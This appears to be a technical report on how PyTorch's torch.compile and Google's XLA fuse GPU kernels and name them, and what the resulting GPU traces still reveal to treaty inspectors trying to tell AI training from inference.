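# Graph compilers and custom fused kernels: what GPU traces still reveal about the workload

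## What a GPU trace records and what inspectors want from it

A GPU trace is a time-ordered record of the programs that ran on a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. Engineers usually collect traces to find out why their software is slow. Inspectors could also use them to check compliance with international agreements on AI. Some proposed agreements would restrict large training runs, which create or change a model, but permit inference, which only runs an existing model. The same chips do both, so an inspector in a data center needs a way to tell which is under way.

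When software is unoptimized, a trace alone is almost enough to identify the workload. But most serious AI software is optimized. Graph compilers (tools that take in a whole model and generate faster programs from it) merge many steps into one, and so do engineers who write GPU programs by hand. The merged program may have a name that means little to an outsider. To see what information an inspector loses, it helps to know what a trace of unoptimized software contains.

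### The question inspectors need to answer

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, smaller ones need neither, and companies may keep running the models they already have. The team estimates that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Because these limits apply only to training, monitoring a chip under this plan starts with working out whether it is doing training or inference.

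*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses rules that could cover deployment as well as training, so inspectors would want to know which model, data and code a chip used. One of the six layers of verification it describes relies on chips that log traces of their own activity. It also lists as an unsolved research problem how someone who can already see the kernels and the memory could verify a workload's code.

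Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check in current regulation in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. Regulators there have relied on the compute figures that developers report.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked the simplest version of the question, whether a GPU is being used for training. They tried to answer it from power draw, temperature and a few other readings taken once a second. A trace is far more detailed, with a separate line for every program the chip ran and times in nanoseconds.

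### Kernels, launches and operators

A program that runs on a GPU is a *kernel*, and each run of it is a *launch*. Kernels are small compared with ordinary programs. One might multiply two matrices and another might apply a function to every number in an array, so a single pass through a large model can take thousands of launches.

People who build models mostly don't write kernels. They write in a framework, very often PyTorch, using *operators*, which are mathematical steps with names such as `aten::mm` for matrix multiplication. By default PyTorch works in *eager mode*, dispatching each operator individually while the program runs (Chu and Li, 2026, *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*). For each operation, the framework first does some work on the CPU, such as parsing Python code and copying data, and then launches one or more kernels on the GPU (Delestrac, Bhattacharjee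 and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-level Analysis of GPU Utilization in ML Training Workloads*). If the CPU can't keep up, the GPU sits idle between kernels, and the gaps are visible in the trace.

Even in eager mode, operators and kernels do not match exactly. Hugging Face's *Profiling in PyTorch (Part 2)* describes the trace of a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector called the bias. The operator `aten::t`, which transposes the matrix, launches no kernel because PyTorch only changes how it reads the same memory. The bias addition has no kernel of its own because the matrix multiplication kernel performs it as an *epilogue*, a small calculation done just before the kernel writes out its result. Some merging therefore happens before any compiler is involved, but there is little of it and it is easy to follow.

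### Where the data in a trace comes from

On NVIDIA hardware, profilers get their data through CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. CUPTI produces several types of records, two of which matter most here.

The first describes a kernel launch as the GPU carried it out. NVIDIA's *6.42. CUpti_ActivityKernel9*, the reference page for one version of this record, lists fields for the kernel's name, its start and end times, the device and stream (a queue of GPU work) it ran in, the number of thread blocks, the number of threads in each block, and the kernel's registers and shared memory. The record has no field for the operator or for tensor shapes, meaning the dimensions of the arrays that the kernel read and wrote. The only direct description of the mathematics is whatever the kernel's author put in its name.

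The other record describes the CPU call that requested the launch. It holds the function called, the call's start and end times, and the process and thread that made the call. NVIDIA's *6.2. CUpti_ActivityAPI* specifies that both records contain the same *correlation ID*. A profiler needs this ID to match the records because launches are asynchronous, and matching by time would often give the wrong answer. The CPU writes a command into a buffer and moves on without checking the GPU's progress, so the kernel may start well after the call has returned, when the CPU is already busy with another operator.

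That connects a kernel to a launch call, but the call doesn't identify the PyTorch operator behind it. PyTorch's own profiler, `torch.profiler`, tags each operator as it runs, and CUPTI passes the tag along to every kernel the operator launches. The alternative is NVTX (NVIDIA Tools Extension), which lets a program mark stretches of its CPU time with text labels. With the right option on, PyTorch opens a range with a label such as `aten::linear` before each operator and closes it afterward. An analysis tool can then find the ranges that were open when the CPU launched a kernel. Ranges nest, since `aten::linear` calls `aten::mm` internally, and the innermost one gives the operator. Chu and Li trust the tags more than the ranges, because a tag records which operator caused the launch, while a range only shows that the launch happened during the operator.

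All the operator names come from the CPU side, as do tensor shapes, which `torch.profiler` can record if the user asks for them. An inspector who receives only the GPU-side records gets kernel names and timings and has to infer the rest.

`torch.profiler` and NVIDIA's system-wide profiler, Nsight Systems, both subscribe to CUPTI and can't share a process. Chu and Li found that Nsight Systems displaces `torch.profiler`, which then writes an empty file with no error message, so they had to run every workload twice. Hardware counters, which measure activity inside a kernel such as memory traffic, require a third tool, Nsight Compute. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent in one monitoring proposal that depends on it, which is too high to leave it running on a production cluster.

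### One feed-forward block in eager mode

A small piece of a real model makes all this easier to picture. Large language models consist mainly of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks in alternation, and many current models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers*, write it as a handful of equations, which come down to

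gate = X·W_gate, up = X·W_up, Y = (SiLU(gate) ⊙ up)·W_down

where X is the input, the three W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two arrays element by element, and SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z) is a smooth function that the block applies to each number separately. The block therefore has three general matrix multiplications (GEMMs), one SiLU and one element-wise multiplication. In eager mode, in single precision on an NVIDIA chip, its forward pass would appear in a trace roughly like this, with the longer names cut down:

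| Operator | Step | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| `aten::mm` | X·W_gate | `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn` |
| `aten::silu` | SiLU(gate) | `vectorized_elementwise_kernel<…silu_kernel…>` |
| `aten::mm` | X·W_up | `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn` |
| `aten::mul` | SiLU(gate) ⊙ up | `vectorized_elementwise_kernel<…MulFunctor…>` |
| `aten::mm` | (…)·W_down | another `sgemm` kernel, possibly with a different tile size |

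The GEMM name, an example from Chu and Li, can be decoded part by part. CUTLASS is an NVIDIA library of matrix routines, `80` is a chip generation, `simt` means the kernel uses the ordinary arithmetic units instead of the specialized matrix units, `sgemm` is a single-precision GEMM, `128x32` is the size of the tile the kernel works on at a time, and `tn` describes how the two matrices are laid out in memory. For other hardware, precisions or sizes, the library would pick a kernel with a different name.

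The kernel name doesn't show which multiplication this is. The gate and up projections have the same dimensions, so they normally get the same kernel, and both recur in every layer. When Chu and Li profiled GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 96 GEMM kernels from this one family took up 6,401 of the 7,313 microseconds of kernel time, or almost nine-tenths. A reader could hardly tell those lines of the table apart by name, and needs the operator column to make sense of them.

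The count of five isn't fixed either, because some developers store the gate and up weights as a single matrix and do both projections in one GEMM. Hugging Face's *PyTorch Native*, a benchmark of the eager SwiGLU activation, takes a joint array of that kind, splits it in half, applies SiLU to one half and multiplies the result by the other.

### Telling the phases of training apart

A training step has three phases. The *forward pass* computes the model's outputs. The *backward pass* works back from the error in those outputs to compute a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The *optimizer step* uses the gradients to update the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. AMD's *Profiling Llama-4 inference with vLLM* shows a trace of a language model running on vLLM, a popular inference server, with calls such as `execute_model`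 and `forward` on the CPU track and the kernels they launched on the GPU track.

In an eager training trace, the backward pass and the optimizer step are easy to identify. PyTorch's differentiation engine labels its CPU-side work with names like `MmBackward0` and `SiluBackward0`, usually on a separate thread. The kernel that differentiates SiLU has `silu_backward` in its name. The backward pass through the SwiGLU block runs two GEMMs for each forward GEMM, one for the input gradient and one for the weight gradient, plus several element-wise kernels. PyTorch then marks the optimizer step with a label containing `Optimizer.step`. Many of the optimizer's kernels have `multi_tensor_apply` in their names because they process long lists of weight arrays instead of working on one layer.

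Backward GEMMs are hard to tell from forward ones because they come from the same libraries and have similar names. A reader with only the GPU side of the trace has to identify them by the neighboring kernels, which are enough in eager mode.

A backward pass followed by an optimizer step is positive evidence of training, whereas inference shows up only as the absence of both, so the length of the trace matters. Delestrac and colleagues point out that training consists of thousands of identical iterations, and they profiled just one, after start-up effects had died away. One complete iteration is enough for an inspector too, but on a large cluster it can last several seconds, and a shorter sample might fall entirely within the forward pass, where training and inference look much alike.

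### Three ways to lose the information

From here on, this report assumes that the trace is genuine. Rahman and Tajdari need the same assumption for their power readings, and they say that a chip whose operator controls all the software would need special hardware to guarantee that the readings are genuine. But a trace can lose much of its meaning even when nobody intends to deceive inspectors, because engineers want their models to run faster.

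*Fusion* merges several operators into one kernel. In eager mode, the SiLU kernel writes its whole result to memory and the multiplication kernel reads it back. A fused kernel avoids that write and read. Zhang and colleagues count four launches for the first stage of SwiGLU (everything before the down projection) in plain PyTorch and two in the inference systems SGLang and vLLM. Their own kernel needs only one launch, and it raised text generation speed by up to 13.2 percent over SGLang on H100s. With that kernel, the five lines of the table shrink to two. The CPU side of the trace also has fewer entries, because PyTorch doesn't dispatch the operators inside a compiler-generated fused kernel one by one. The correlation ID still leads back to a launch, but not to an `aten::silu` or `aten::mul`.

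A kernel's name can stop describing the operations inside it, a loss that often accompanies fusion but is separate from it. In an example from AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens*, PyTorch's compiler combines the SiLU and the multiplication into a kernel called `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2`, whose name still includes both operators. Other tools number their kernels or name them after an internal template, and an engineer who writes a kernel by hand can call it anything.

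A program can also combine many launches into one. A *CUDA graph* is a recorded sequence of launches that the program replays with a single call, so the CPU doesn't have to request each kernel. The kernels still run one after another, and CUPTI can still report them individually, but NVIDIA's *6.1. CUPTI Activity API* also lists a record type for the execution of a whole graph. The same replay can therefore appear in a trace as hundreds of lines or just one, depending on the profiler's settings. Either way, the NVTX labels disappear because PyTorch doesn't dispatch any operators during a replay. A *megakernel* goes further and runs all or much of a pass through the model in one long-running kernel, so there are no separate launches for any profiler to record.

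## How torch.compile fuses operators and names the result

`torch.compile` is PyTorch's graph compiler. A developer passes a model to it in one line of code, and when the model first runs, the compiler translates it into kernels made for that model and chip. *Flashlight* (2025) cites average speedups of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training, across more than 180 models on NVIDIA's A100 chips. Many teams will want gains that large, so inspectors should expect to find compiled code in PyTorch traces. Current versions of the compiler include the names of the fused operators in the name of each kernel they generate, but these kernel names leave out a good deal.

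### Capturing the model as a graph

In eager mode, PyTorch handles one operator at a time, so a compiler has no complete plan of the model to optimize. TorchDynamo, the first stage of `torch.compile`, builds that plan. As *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes, TorchDynamo analyzes the program's Python bytecode (the simple instructions Python translates a program into before running it) and extracts the PyTorch operations into an *FX graph*, a list of operators with a record of which ones feed into which.

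A Python program can take different paths on different inputs, and Dynamo captures only the path the program takes during the current call. It also stores *guards*, which check the assumptions behind that path, such as an input's data type or size. *Trident* (2026) calls a graph together with its guards a *specialization*. If a later call doesn't fit any stored specialization, Dynamo captures the model again and the compiler produces another set of kernels. One model can therefore leave several sets of kernels in a trace, for example when its input sizes vary, although the compiler can also generate code that works for a range of sizes.

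Dynamo can't always capture a whole model. When it reaches Python code that it can't translate, it ends the graph, lets Python run that code normally and starts a new graph afterward. Developers try to avoid these *graph breaks* because they slow the model down. The breaks help someone reading the trace, since any operators between two graphs run in eager mode and keep their eager names.

### Separate modules for the forward and backward passes

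In eager mode, PyTorch works out the backward pass as the program runs. AOTAutograd, the second stage of the compiler, does it ahead of time. According to *TorchInductor: Deep Dive*, a set of technical notes on the compiler, AOTAutograd traces the forward and backward passes together as one joint graph, then splits it in two. The last stage, TorchInductor (or Inductor), compiles each half into its own module. The log for a model trained without graph breaks should contain exactly two compiled modules, one forward and one backward, according to PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* (2023). Inference needs only a forward module.

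The forward modules for training and inference can also differ, because only the training module has to write out intermediate results for the backward module to use.

A backward module is as good a sign of training as an eager backward pass, but a trace contains launches, not modules, so a reader has to find where one module ends and the other begins. The CPU side of a `torch.profiler` trace makes this easy. An eager trace labels each backward operator, while a compiled trace has a single `CompiledFunctionBackward` event that launches the backward kernels. That event identifies the backward phase but not the individual operators in it.

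Developers can also turn on explicit labels. PyTorch's `TORCHINDUCTOR_ANNOTATE_TRAINING` setting puts NVTX ranges around the phases of training. *[RFC] Performance profiling at scale with detailed NVTX annotations* demonstrates the setting and reports that traces of full training runs were too large to browse in Nsight Systems. In the same demonstration, a companion setting labeled every array that the compiled code produced, with names such as `forward_buf0` and `backward_buf42`. For kernels inside CUDA graphs, PyTorch documents a separate opt-in annotation that marks backward work. An ordinary trace will have none of these labels, because training doesn't require them, but an inspector could ask for them.

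Compiling a model does not compile its optimizer. Unless the developer compiles the optimizer separately, it runs in eager mode, and its `multi_tensor_apply` kernels remain recognizable in the trace.

This part of the pipeline also rewrites complicated operators in terms of roughly 250 simple ones, because writing compiler rules for every PyTorch operator would be tedious. This step is called *decomposition*. SiLU, for example, becomes a sigmoid and a multiplication, or still more basic arithmetic. Each piece keeps a tag, `original_aten`, with the name of the operator it came from, and Inductor later uses these tags to build kernel names. ATen is PyTorch's library of basic operators and the source of the `aten::` prefix in eager traces.

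### What Inductor fuses

Inductor translates the graph again, this time into loops. According to *Optimus* (2026), Inductor fuses operations at this stage by grouping them and generating one kernel for each group. For GPUs, it writes the kernels in Triton, OpenAI's Python-based language for GPU programming.

Red Hat's *why is pytorch compile so fast* (2026) illustrates the saving with an example that multiplies two arrays, adds a bias and applies a sigmoid. As three separate kernels, this takes eight memory operations. The multiplication and addition each read two arrays and write one, and the sigmoid reads one and writes one. A fused kernel needs only four, because it reads the three original inputs, keeps intermediate results in the chip's registers and writes only the final result. Both versions do the same arithmetic, but steps this simple spend most of their time waiting for memory,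 so halving the traffic can nearly halve the time.

Elementwise steps like these fuse almost automatically. Inductor's loop representation expresses each one as a formula for a single element of the output, and the compiler can substitute one formula into the next before it starts grouping operations. In *How to turn off inlining / force materialization in TorchInductor during torch.compile?*, a user tried to prevent this for `sin(cos(x))`, but the two functions still came out as one kernel with both of the suggested settings at zero.

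For everything else, Inductor tests which pairs of operations it could fuse and scores them to decide which to fuse first, since one fusion can rule out another. Inductor's designer explained the rules in *TorchInductor*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum. Elementwise steps can fuse with each other, with matrix multiplications and convolutions that use Inductor's own templates, and with *reductions*, which combine many numbers into one, such as a sum or a mean. Several reductions can also share a kernel. In *config.py*, the settings file in Debian Linux's copy of PyTorch 2.6, one fusion can cover up to 64 graph nodes.

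### What it leaves to the libraries

By default, Inductor calls a vendor library for matrix multiplication. It generates nearly all other kernels from scratch, but NVIDIA and AMD have spent years tuning their GEMM kernels, and a generated one is often no faster. As *PyGraph* (2025) notes, a compiled module can therefore contain both Triton kernels and kernels from libraries such as cuBLAS and CUTLASS. The library kernels keep the names the vendor gave them.

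Inductor has its own GEMM templates, which can absorb the elementwise steps that follow a multiplication as an epilogue. Epilogue fusion is on by default in Debian's settings file, but it applies only to GEMMs that use a template. Inductor tries its Triton templates for ordinary GEMMs only if the user turns on a slower search called *max-autotune*. The compiler then times the library kernel against several versions of the template on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. It can also time the fused epilogue against a separate kernel for the same steps.

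Two clusters could run the same model with the same settings and still produce different traces because their timings differed. A trace from the first minutes of a job may also include many trial launches that aren't part of the model's real work.

PyTorch's profiling guide gives an idea of how much of the time stays with the libraries. It breaks down the forward module of mixnet_l, an image-recognition network, in a training run with descriptive kernel names turned on:

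| Kind of kernel | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Pointwise (Inductor) | 28.58% |
| Reduction (Inductor) | 13.85% |
| Persistent reduction (Inductor) | 3.89% |
| Matrix multiplication and convolution (libraries) | 56.57% |

The shares add up to almost 103 percent because PyTorch divides kernel times measured with the profiler on by the total time measured with it off, and profiling slows the kernels a little. As a share of GPU time alone, the library kernels took about 55 percent.

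Large language models spend more of their time on GEMMs than convolutional image networks do, as Chu and Li found with GPT-2, so an image network isn't a good guide to them. Compilation should, if anything, raise the GEMMs' share, because fusion speeds up the other steps and leaves the GEMMs unchanged. So in a typical language model, the kernels that do most of the arithmetic keep the same kind of names they had in eager mode. The new names apply to the smaller steps in between, which an inspector needs to tell apart GEMMs that look alike.

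### The naming rule

AMD documents Inductor's naming pattern because TraceLens, its tool for analyzing traces, reads the names to work out what each kernel did:

`triton_{category}_fused_{operators}_{index}`

The index is a counter within one compiled graph, so the forward and backward modules can both have a kernel number 2. The category is the first three letters of one of six types:

| Prefix | Category | What the kernel does |
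|---|---|---|
| `triton_poi_` | pointwise | Computes each element separately, as in addition or SiLU |
| `triton_red_` | reduction | Combines many elements into one by looping over them |
| `triton_per_` | persistent reduction | Does the same for rows short enough (around 1,024 elements) to keep on the chip |
| `triton_tem_` | template | Fills in a prewritten design, mainly for GEMMs, sometimes with an epilogue |
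| `triton_for_` | foreach | Applies an operation to a whole list of arrays at once |
| `triton_spl_` | split scan | Computes running totals, which typical workloads rarely need |

The `for` category is the most relevant one for determining whether a workload is training. According to AMD, these kernels typically carry out optimizer updates. Optimizer updates produce them only if the developer has compiled the optimizer, and a program could process a list of arrays for another reason. Still, a `triton_for_` kernel that recurs at the end of every iteration would be hard to explain as inference.

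Debian's copy of the naming function collects the operators that went into a kernel, removes duplicates and lists the rest alphabetically in the kernel's name. The name therefore doesn't show the order of the steps or how often each one occurred. For example, sin(cos(x)) and cos(sin(x)) both give a kernel with `fused_cos_sin` in its name. The description of the original code change, PyTorch's *Have kernel names include fused ops*, includes a caveat that the order in the name may not match the order of execution.

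A more realistic case is RMSNorm, a normalization step common in current language models. It computes

x · rsqrt(mean(x²) + ε) · weight

where rsqrt is one divided by the square root and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The steps run in the order square, mean, add, rsqrt, multiply, multiply. In AMD's example the kernel is `triton_red_fused_add_mean_mul_pow_rsqrt_0`, with the steps in alphabetical order and only one `mul`. The next kernel in the same model also adds the output of an earlier layer before it normalizes. Its name is `triton_red_fused__unsafe_view_add_mean_mul_pow_rsqrt_1`. The extra addition is invisible, because `add` was already in the list. The only new entry, `_unsafe_view`, is a reshaping step that does no arithmetic.

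TraceLens has the same gaps. It estimates a kernel's arithmetic by adding up a fixed number of operations for each operator in the name and multiplying the sum by the number of elements, so it gives both RMSNorm kernels the same figure, 0.470 billion operations. Memory traffic does distinguish them, at 256 MB for one and 384 MB for the other.

PyTorch also has a setting meant to limit a kernel's name to ten operators. It dates from the original code change and is still in the 2.6 settings file, but the naming function in that version joins all the operators without using it, so the setting appears to be a leftover. Older versions may have applied the limit, so a name with exactly ten operators in an old trace could be incomplete.

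Another setting, `descriptive_names`, controls which names go into the list. Each option draws on a different stage of the pipeline:

- `original_aten`, the default, uses the tags from before decomposition. A kernel that computes SiLU has `silu` in its name even though the compiler has replaced SiLU with simpler steps.
- `torch` uses the functions in Dynamo's graph, which are closer to what the developer wrote.
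- `inductor_node` uses the individual nodes of the graph that Inductor received. This version of the list keeps repeated steps.
- `False` leaves the operators out.

Even with the default, the name depends on how the developer wrote the model. The RMSNorm example has five operators in its name because its code spells out the formula. A developer who calls PyTorch's built-in layer normalization gets a kernel with `native_layer_norm` in its name, which is much easier to recognize.

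### Backward operators in kernel names

The most useful word an inspector could find in a kernel name is `backward`, and the default setting preserves it in many cases. Some PyTorch operators exist only to compute gradients. ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a gradient operator called `threshold_backward`, and layer normalization has `native_layer_norm_backward`. When the backward graph contains one of these operators, its name is included in the kernel name like any other operator's. Inspectors can see this evidence even if they receive only the GPU-side records.

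Many gradients don't need a special operator, however. The gradient of a multiplication is two more multiplications, and backward GEMMs usually run as library kernels with ordinary names. The kernel name for SiLU's gradient contains `silu_backward` if PyTorch records the gradient as a single operator. If PyTorch writes it out as a formula instead, the name contains only operators such as `add`, `mul`, `sigmoid` and `sub`, which don't identify it as part of training. Finding `backward` in a kernel name is therefore strong evidence of training, but its absence is hardly evidence either way.

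In version 2.6, the `torch` option is even less useful to an inspector than the default. The naming function skips backward steps because they lack the source-function record it looks for. Later versions use the name of the corresponding forward function and add `backward`, which would make the option more useful than the default.

An inspector could sometimes tell training from inference by the name of a forward kernel, even in a sample that contains no backward pass. Batch normalization computes statistics from the current batch in training and uses stored ones in inference. In PyTorch's mixnet_l example, the reduction that takes the most time is the training version, `triton_red_fused__native_batch_norm_legit_functional_16`. PyTorch normally compiles the inference version under another operator name, `_native_batch_norm_legit_no_training`. This method works mainly for image models, since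 large language models normally use RMSNorm or layer normalization, which do the same calculation in both cases.

### When every kernel has the same name

Kernel names include the category and the operators only when the setting `unique_kernel_names` is on. When it is off, the kernels are named `triton_0`, `triton_1` and so on according to AMD, but all are named just `triton_` according to PyTorch's profiling guide and the comments in its settings file. Someone reading the trace could follow `triton_1` from one iteration to the next, but would need the launch dimensions or tensor shapes to distinguish kernels that are all named `triton_`.

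The generic name `triton_` was meant to save compile time and make names easier to read, not to keep outsiders from reading traces. Compiling a Triton kernel takes time, so PyTorch stores the result and looks it up by the kernel's source code, which includes its name. If a model contains the same elementwise calculation in two places and the compiler names the copies `triton_poi_fused_add_mul_3` and `triton_poi_fused_add_mul_8`, their source code differs by one character and PyTorch compiles both. If both are named `triton_`, PyTorch finds the first result and reuses it for the second. Gimelshein made the long names optional in *put descriptive kernel names behind config* because they were "often long and confusing".

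Descriptive names have been on by default since PyTorch 2.6. AMD checked the source code and found that they were off in versions 2.4 and 2.5, and the settings files support this finding. An old copy in Android's source repository turns descriptive names on only if the user sets an environment variable to 1, while the 2.6 file uses 1 as the default. PyTorch's profiling guide, last updated in December 2025, is out of date and still describes the names as off by default to improve the chance of a cache hit.

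An inspector should therefore expect descriptive names from a recent PyTorch installation. Generic names would suggest an old version or a deliberately chosen setting, which a team might have chosen innocently to speed up compilation. The compiler fixes the names when it generates the kernel, so descriptive names can't be restored in an existing trace, but the developer can set one environment variable, recompile and record a new trace.

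### The SwiGLU block after compilation

The feed-forward block that took five kernels in eager mode takes four in AMD's compiled example. Three are GEMMs, and the fourth is the fused kernel `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2`. AMD traced it on an MI300X chip with PyTorch 2.11, in a small transformer block processing 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens each.

The profiler had recorded shapes, so the trace shows that one input is 8 × 4,096 × 8,192 and the other is 32,768 × 8,192. Both contain 268,435,456 two-byte elements, since 8 × 4,096 is 32,768. The `_unsafe_view` in the name is the step that converts between the two shapes.

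TraceLens gets the memory traffic from the shapes alone. The kernel reads both arrays and writes one result of the same size:

3 × 268,435,456 × 2 bytes = 1,610,612,736 bytes, or 1,536 MB

For the arithmetic it needs the name. TraceLens counts nothing for `_unsafe_view`, one operation per element for `mul` and four for `silu`:

5 × 268,435,456 = 1.342 billion operations (1.342 GFLOP)

The kernel ran for 505.3 microseconds, moving 3.19 terabytes per second and performing 2.66 trillion operations per second. It performs less than one operation per byte moved, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. This is typical of the steps that Inductor fuses.

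If the same kernel had a generic name, TraceLens would find no operators in the name and report zero GFLOP. It would still report 1,536 MB, because that figure doesn't depend on the name. If the profiler hadn't recorded shapes, TraceLens would have to use the files in Inductor's cache, where a comment above each kernel lists the original operators.

A reading of zero for the fused kernel matters little in a system that limits training runs by their total FLOP, because the kernel does very little of the arithmetic. In AMD's block, each token enters the feed-forward layer as 2,048 numbers, and the gate projection turns them into 8,192. Counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, that GEMM takes 2 × 32,768 × 2,048 × 8,192, or about 1.1 trillion operations. The three GEMMs together take 3.3 trillion, and the fused kernel adds 0.04 percent to that. An inspector who measured the GEMMs and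 ignored every Triton kernel in the block would still have an excellent estimate of the total.

The kernel's purpose is harder to work out. Without the name, a reader knows only that the kernel took in two arrays of 268 million elements and produced one, and that it ran between GEMMs of matching sizes. SwiGLU fits that description, but so would an ordinary multiplication.

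## How XLA fuses operators and what its annotations keep

XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra), maintained by the open-source OpenXLA project, is the graph compiler behind JAX, Google's Python framework for machine learning. It can also compile models written in the older TensorFlow, and it generates code for GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. XLA's kernel names usually contain less information than Inductor's, but XLA also labels the steps of a program with the framework operations and source lines they came from, and profilers can attach those labels to the kernels in a trace. How much an inspector can learn from a JAX trace depends mostly on whether it includes these labels.

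### From HLO to a GPU kernel

A developer compiles a JAX function by wrapping it in `jax.jit`. On the first call, JAX records the function's operations without computing real values and passes them to XLA as a graph in *HLO* (High-Level Optimizer or High-Level Operations; sources differ). HLO is the counterpart of PyTorch's FX graph, but its operations are more basic. For example, GELU, an activation function similar to SiLU, is a single operator in PyTorch but takes nine arithmetic instructions in an example from OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters*. Each HLO instruction includes the data type and shape of its result, so HLO text always shows how large the arrays are.

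XLA then rewrites the graph in a long series of passes. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* follows a small attention-like block through 71 of them. The block contains a matrix multiplication, RMSNorm, softmax (which turns a row of numbers into proportions) and another matrix multiplication. One pass replaces a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625, because division is slow. The fusion pass reduces about 25 operations to 6. Toulme used a TPU, but HLO has the same notation for fusions on GPUs.

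XLA can get from HLO to a GPU kernel in three ways. It can replace an operation with a *custom call*, an instruction that runs outside code, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication or cuDNN for convolutions. It can divide the work into tiles and generate the kernel through Triton, as Inductor does. Or it can use its own code generators, called *emitters*, which translate the HLO step by step into the intermediate language of LLVM, a compiler toolkit.

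A JAX trace can therefore mix vendor kernel names with generated ones, much like a trace from `torch.compile`. In one profile on GitHub, XLA compiled a training function for NequIP, a neural network for atomic structures, into about 300 kernels, and about half were cuBLAS or CUTLASS calls.

XLA has seven emitters and picks one according to the fusion's *hero*, the operation that matters most for how the kernel divides work among threads. For example, threads have to exchange data through the chip's shared memory to transpose an array efficiently, and they have to combine partial results in a reduction. Elementwise steps require neither, so they can use the same division of work as a transpose or a reduction. If a fusion has no hero with a special emitter, XLA uses the loop emitter, in which each thread computes a few elements of the output.

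GELU has only elementwise steps, so it gets the loop emitter. OpenXLA's example applies it to an array of 6 × 512 × 4,096 numbers. The kernel runs 24,576 blocks of 128 threads, and each thread handles four elements:

24,576 × 128 × 4 = 12,582,912 = 6 × 512 × 4,096

CUPTI records each launch's block and thread counts. A reader who knew the loop emitter's pattern could work out the array's size from the GPU side of the trace alone, but could not tell that the kernel computed GELU.

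XLA's GPU team planned to switch in January 2024 from fixed fusion rules to a cost model, which estimates whether each fusion would save time. Those estimates depend on the chip, so the same program can compile to different kernels on two GPU generations.

### How a fusion gets its name

In HLO, a fusion is an instruction that refers to a separate block of code containing the merged steps. Each fusion has a *kind*, which is `kLoop` in the GELU example and usually `kInput` for GPU fusions built around a reduction. XLA names the generated kernel after the fusion instruction.

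The plainest name is the word `fusion` with a number to make it unique. Toulme's small block has a `fusion.2` and a `fusion.5`, and a file listing in OpenXLA's *Dump HLO & LLO computations* has a `fusion.51157`. Such a name shows only that XLA merged some operations. The number doesn't identify a type of operation, and it can change after a small edit to the program.

XLA often gives fusions more descriptive names. OpenXLA's *Debug OOM errors with XProf* includes an `xor_convert_fusion`, named after two of its operations. The `add_sqrt_fusion` in Toulme's block also contains a multiplication, which its name omits. Inductor's default names are more complete because they list every operator in the kernel.

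Some descriptive names are misleading. In Toulme's example, `multiply_reduce_fusion` at first computed the sum of squares for RMSNorm. A later pass moved the block's first matrix multiplication into that fusion, but the name didn't change. A reader who estimated arithmetic from names would miss most of the work in that kernel. This mistake is less likely on GPUs, where matrix multiplications usually go to a library or to Triton and keep a recognizable name.

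XLA's kernel names also lack `backward`, the most useful word in Inductor's names. HLO has hardly any operations that exist only to compute gradients, so a fused gradient usually looks like any other calculation. The numbers in the names don't help either. The tool described in AMD's *Generate a JAX performance report* (2026) strips them and groups kernels by the rest of the name, so it would list a program full of plain `fusion` kernels as one row.

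An array's shape can help identify a workload when the operation's name is uninformative. An error log in *TPU Memory problem when saving model checkpoint*, a 2022 thread on Hugging Face's forum, includes a 977-megabyte array from an operation labeled only as a numbered fusion. The array's shape, 8 × 128 × 250,027, looks very much like a language model's scores for every word piece in a vocabulary of about 250,000, at 128 positions in each of 8 texts. The shape identifies the kind of model, but both training and inference can produce such an array.

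### One function for the whole training step

`torch.compile` puts the forward and backward passes in separate modules and normally doesn't compile the optimizer. JAX developers often compile all three as one function. Google's *Profile and debug JAX on GPU with XProf and Nsight Systems* includes a typical small example, `train_step`, for a model with two weight matrices and a GELU between them. Within a single `jax.jit`, the function computes the loss and its gradients with `jax.value_and_grad`, then updates each weight `p` to `p - LR * g`, where `g` is the weight's gradient and `LR` is the learning rate, 0.001.

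XLA receives the training step as one graph, so nothing in the compiled program marks where the backward pass begins. The order of the kernels depends on which results each operation needs. XLA could update the second weight matrix as soon as its gradient is ready, before computing the gradient for the first. It could also merge the subtraction in the update with neighboring operations, leaving no separate optimizer kernel.

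The CPU side of the trace doesn't show the boundary between the forward and backward passes either. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling JAX programs on GPU*, each call of a compiled function appears in Nsight Systems as an `XlaModule` range, with smaller `Thunk` ranges inside it. (A thunk is one unit of work for XLA's runtime, such as launching a kernel.) The trace has no equivalent of PyTorch's `CompiledFunctionBackward`. Developers can add their own labels around the call, but these help little. In Google's example, the label `sgd_update` covers the entire call to `train_step`, including both passes.

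The number of matrix multiplications is a better clue. In Google's tutorial, `forward_only` runs the same model without a loss or gradients and needs two of them. `train_step` needs those two plus three more: two for the gradients of the weight matrices, and one to carry the error back through the second matrix to the first. It doesn't need a sixth because it doesn't compute a gradient with respect to the input data. The difference is large, but a reader has to know the model to be sure that the extra three multiplications aren't just more layers.

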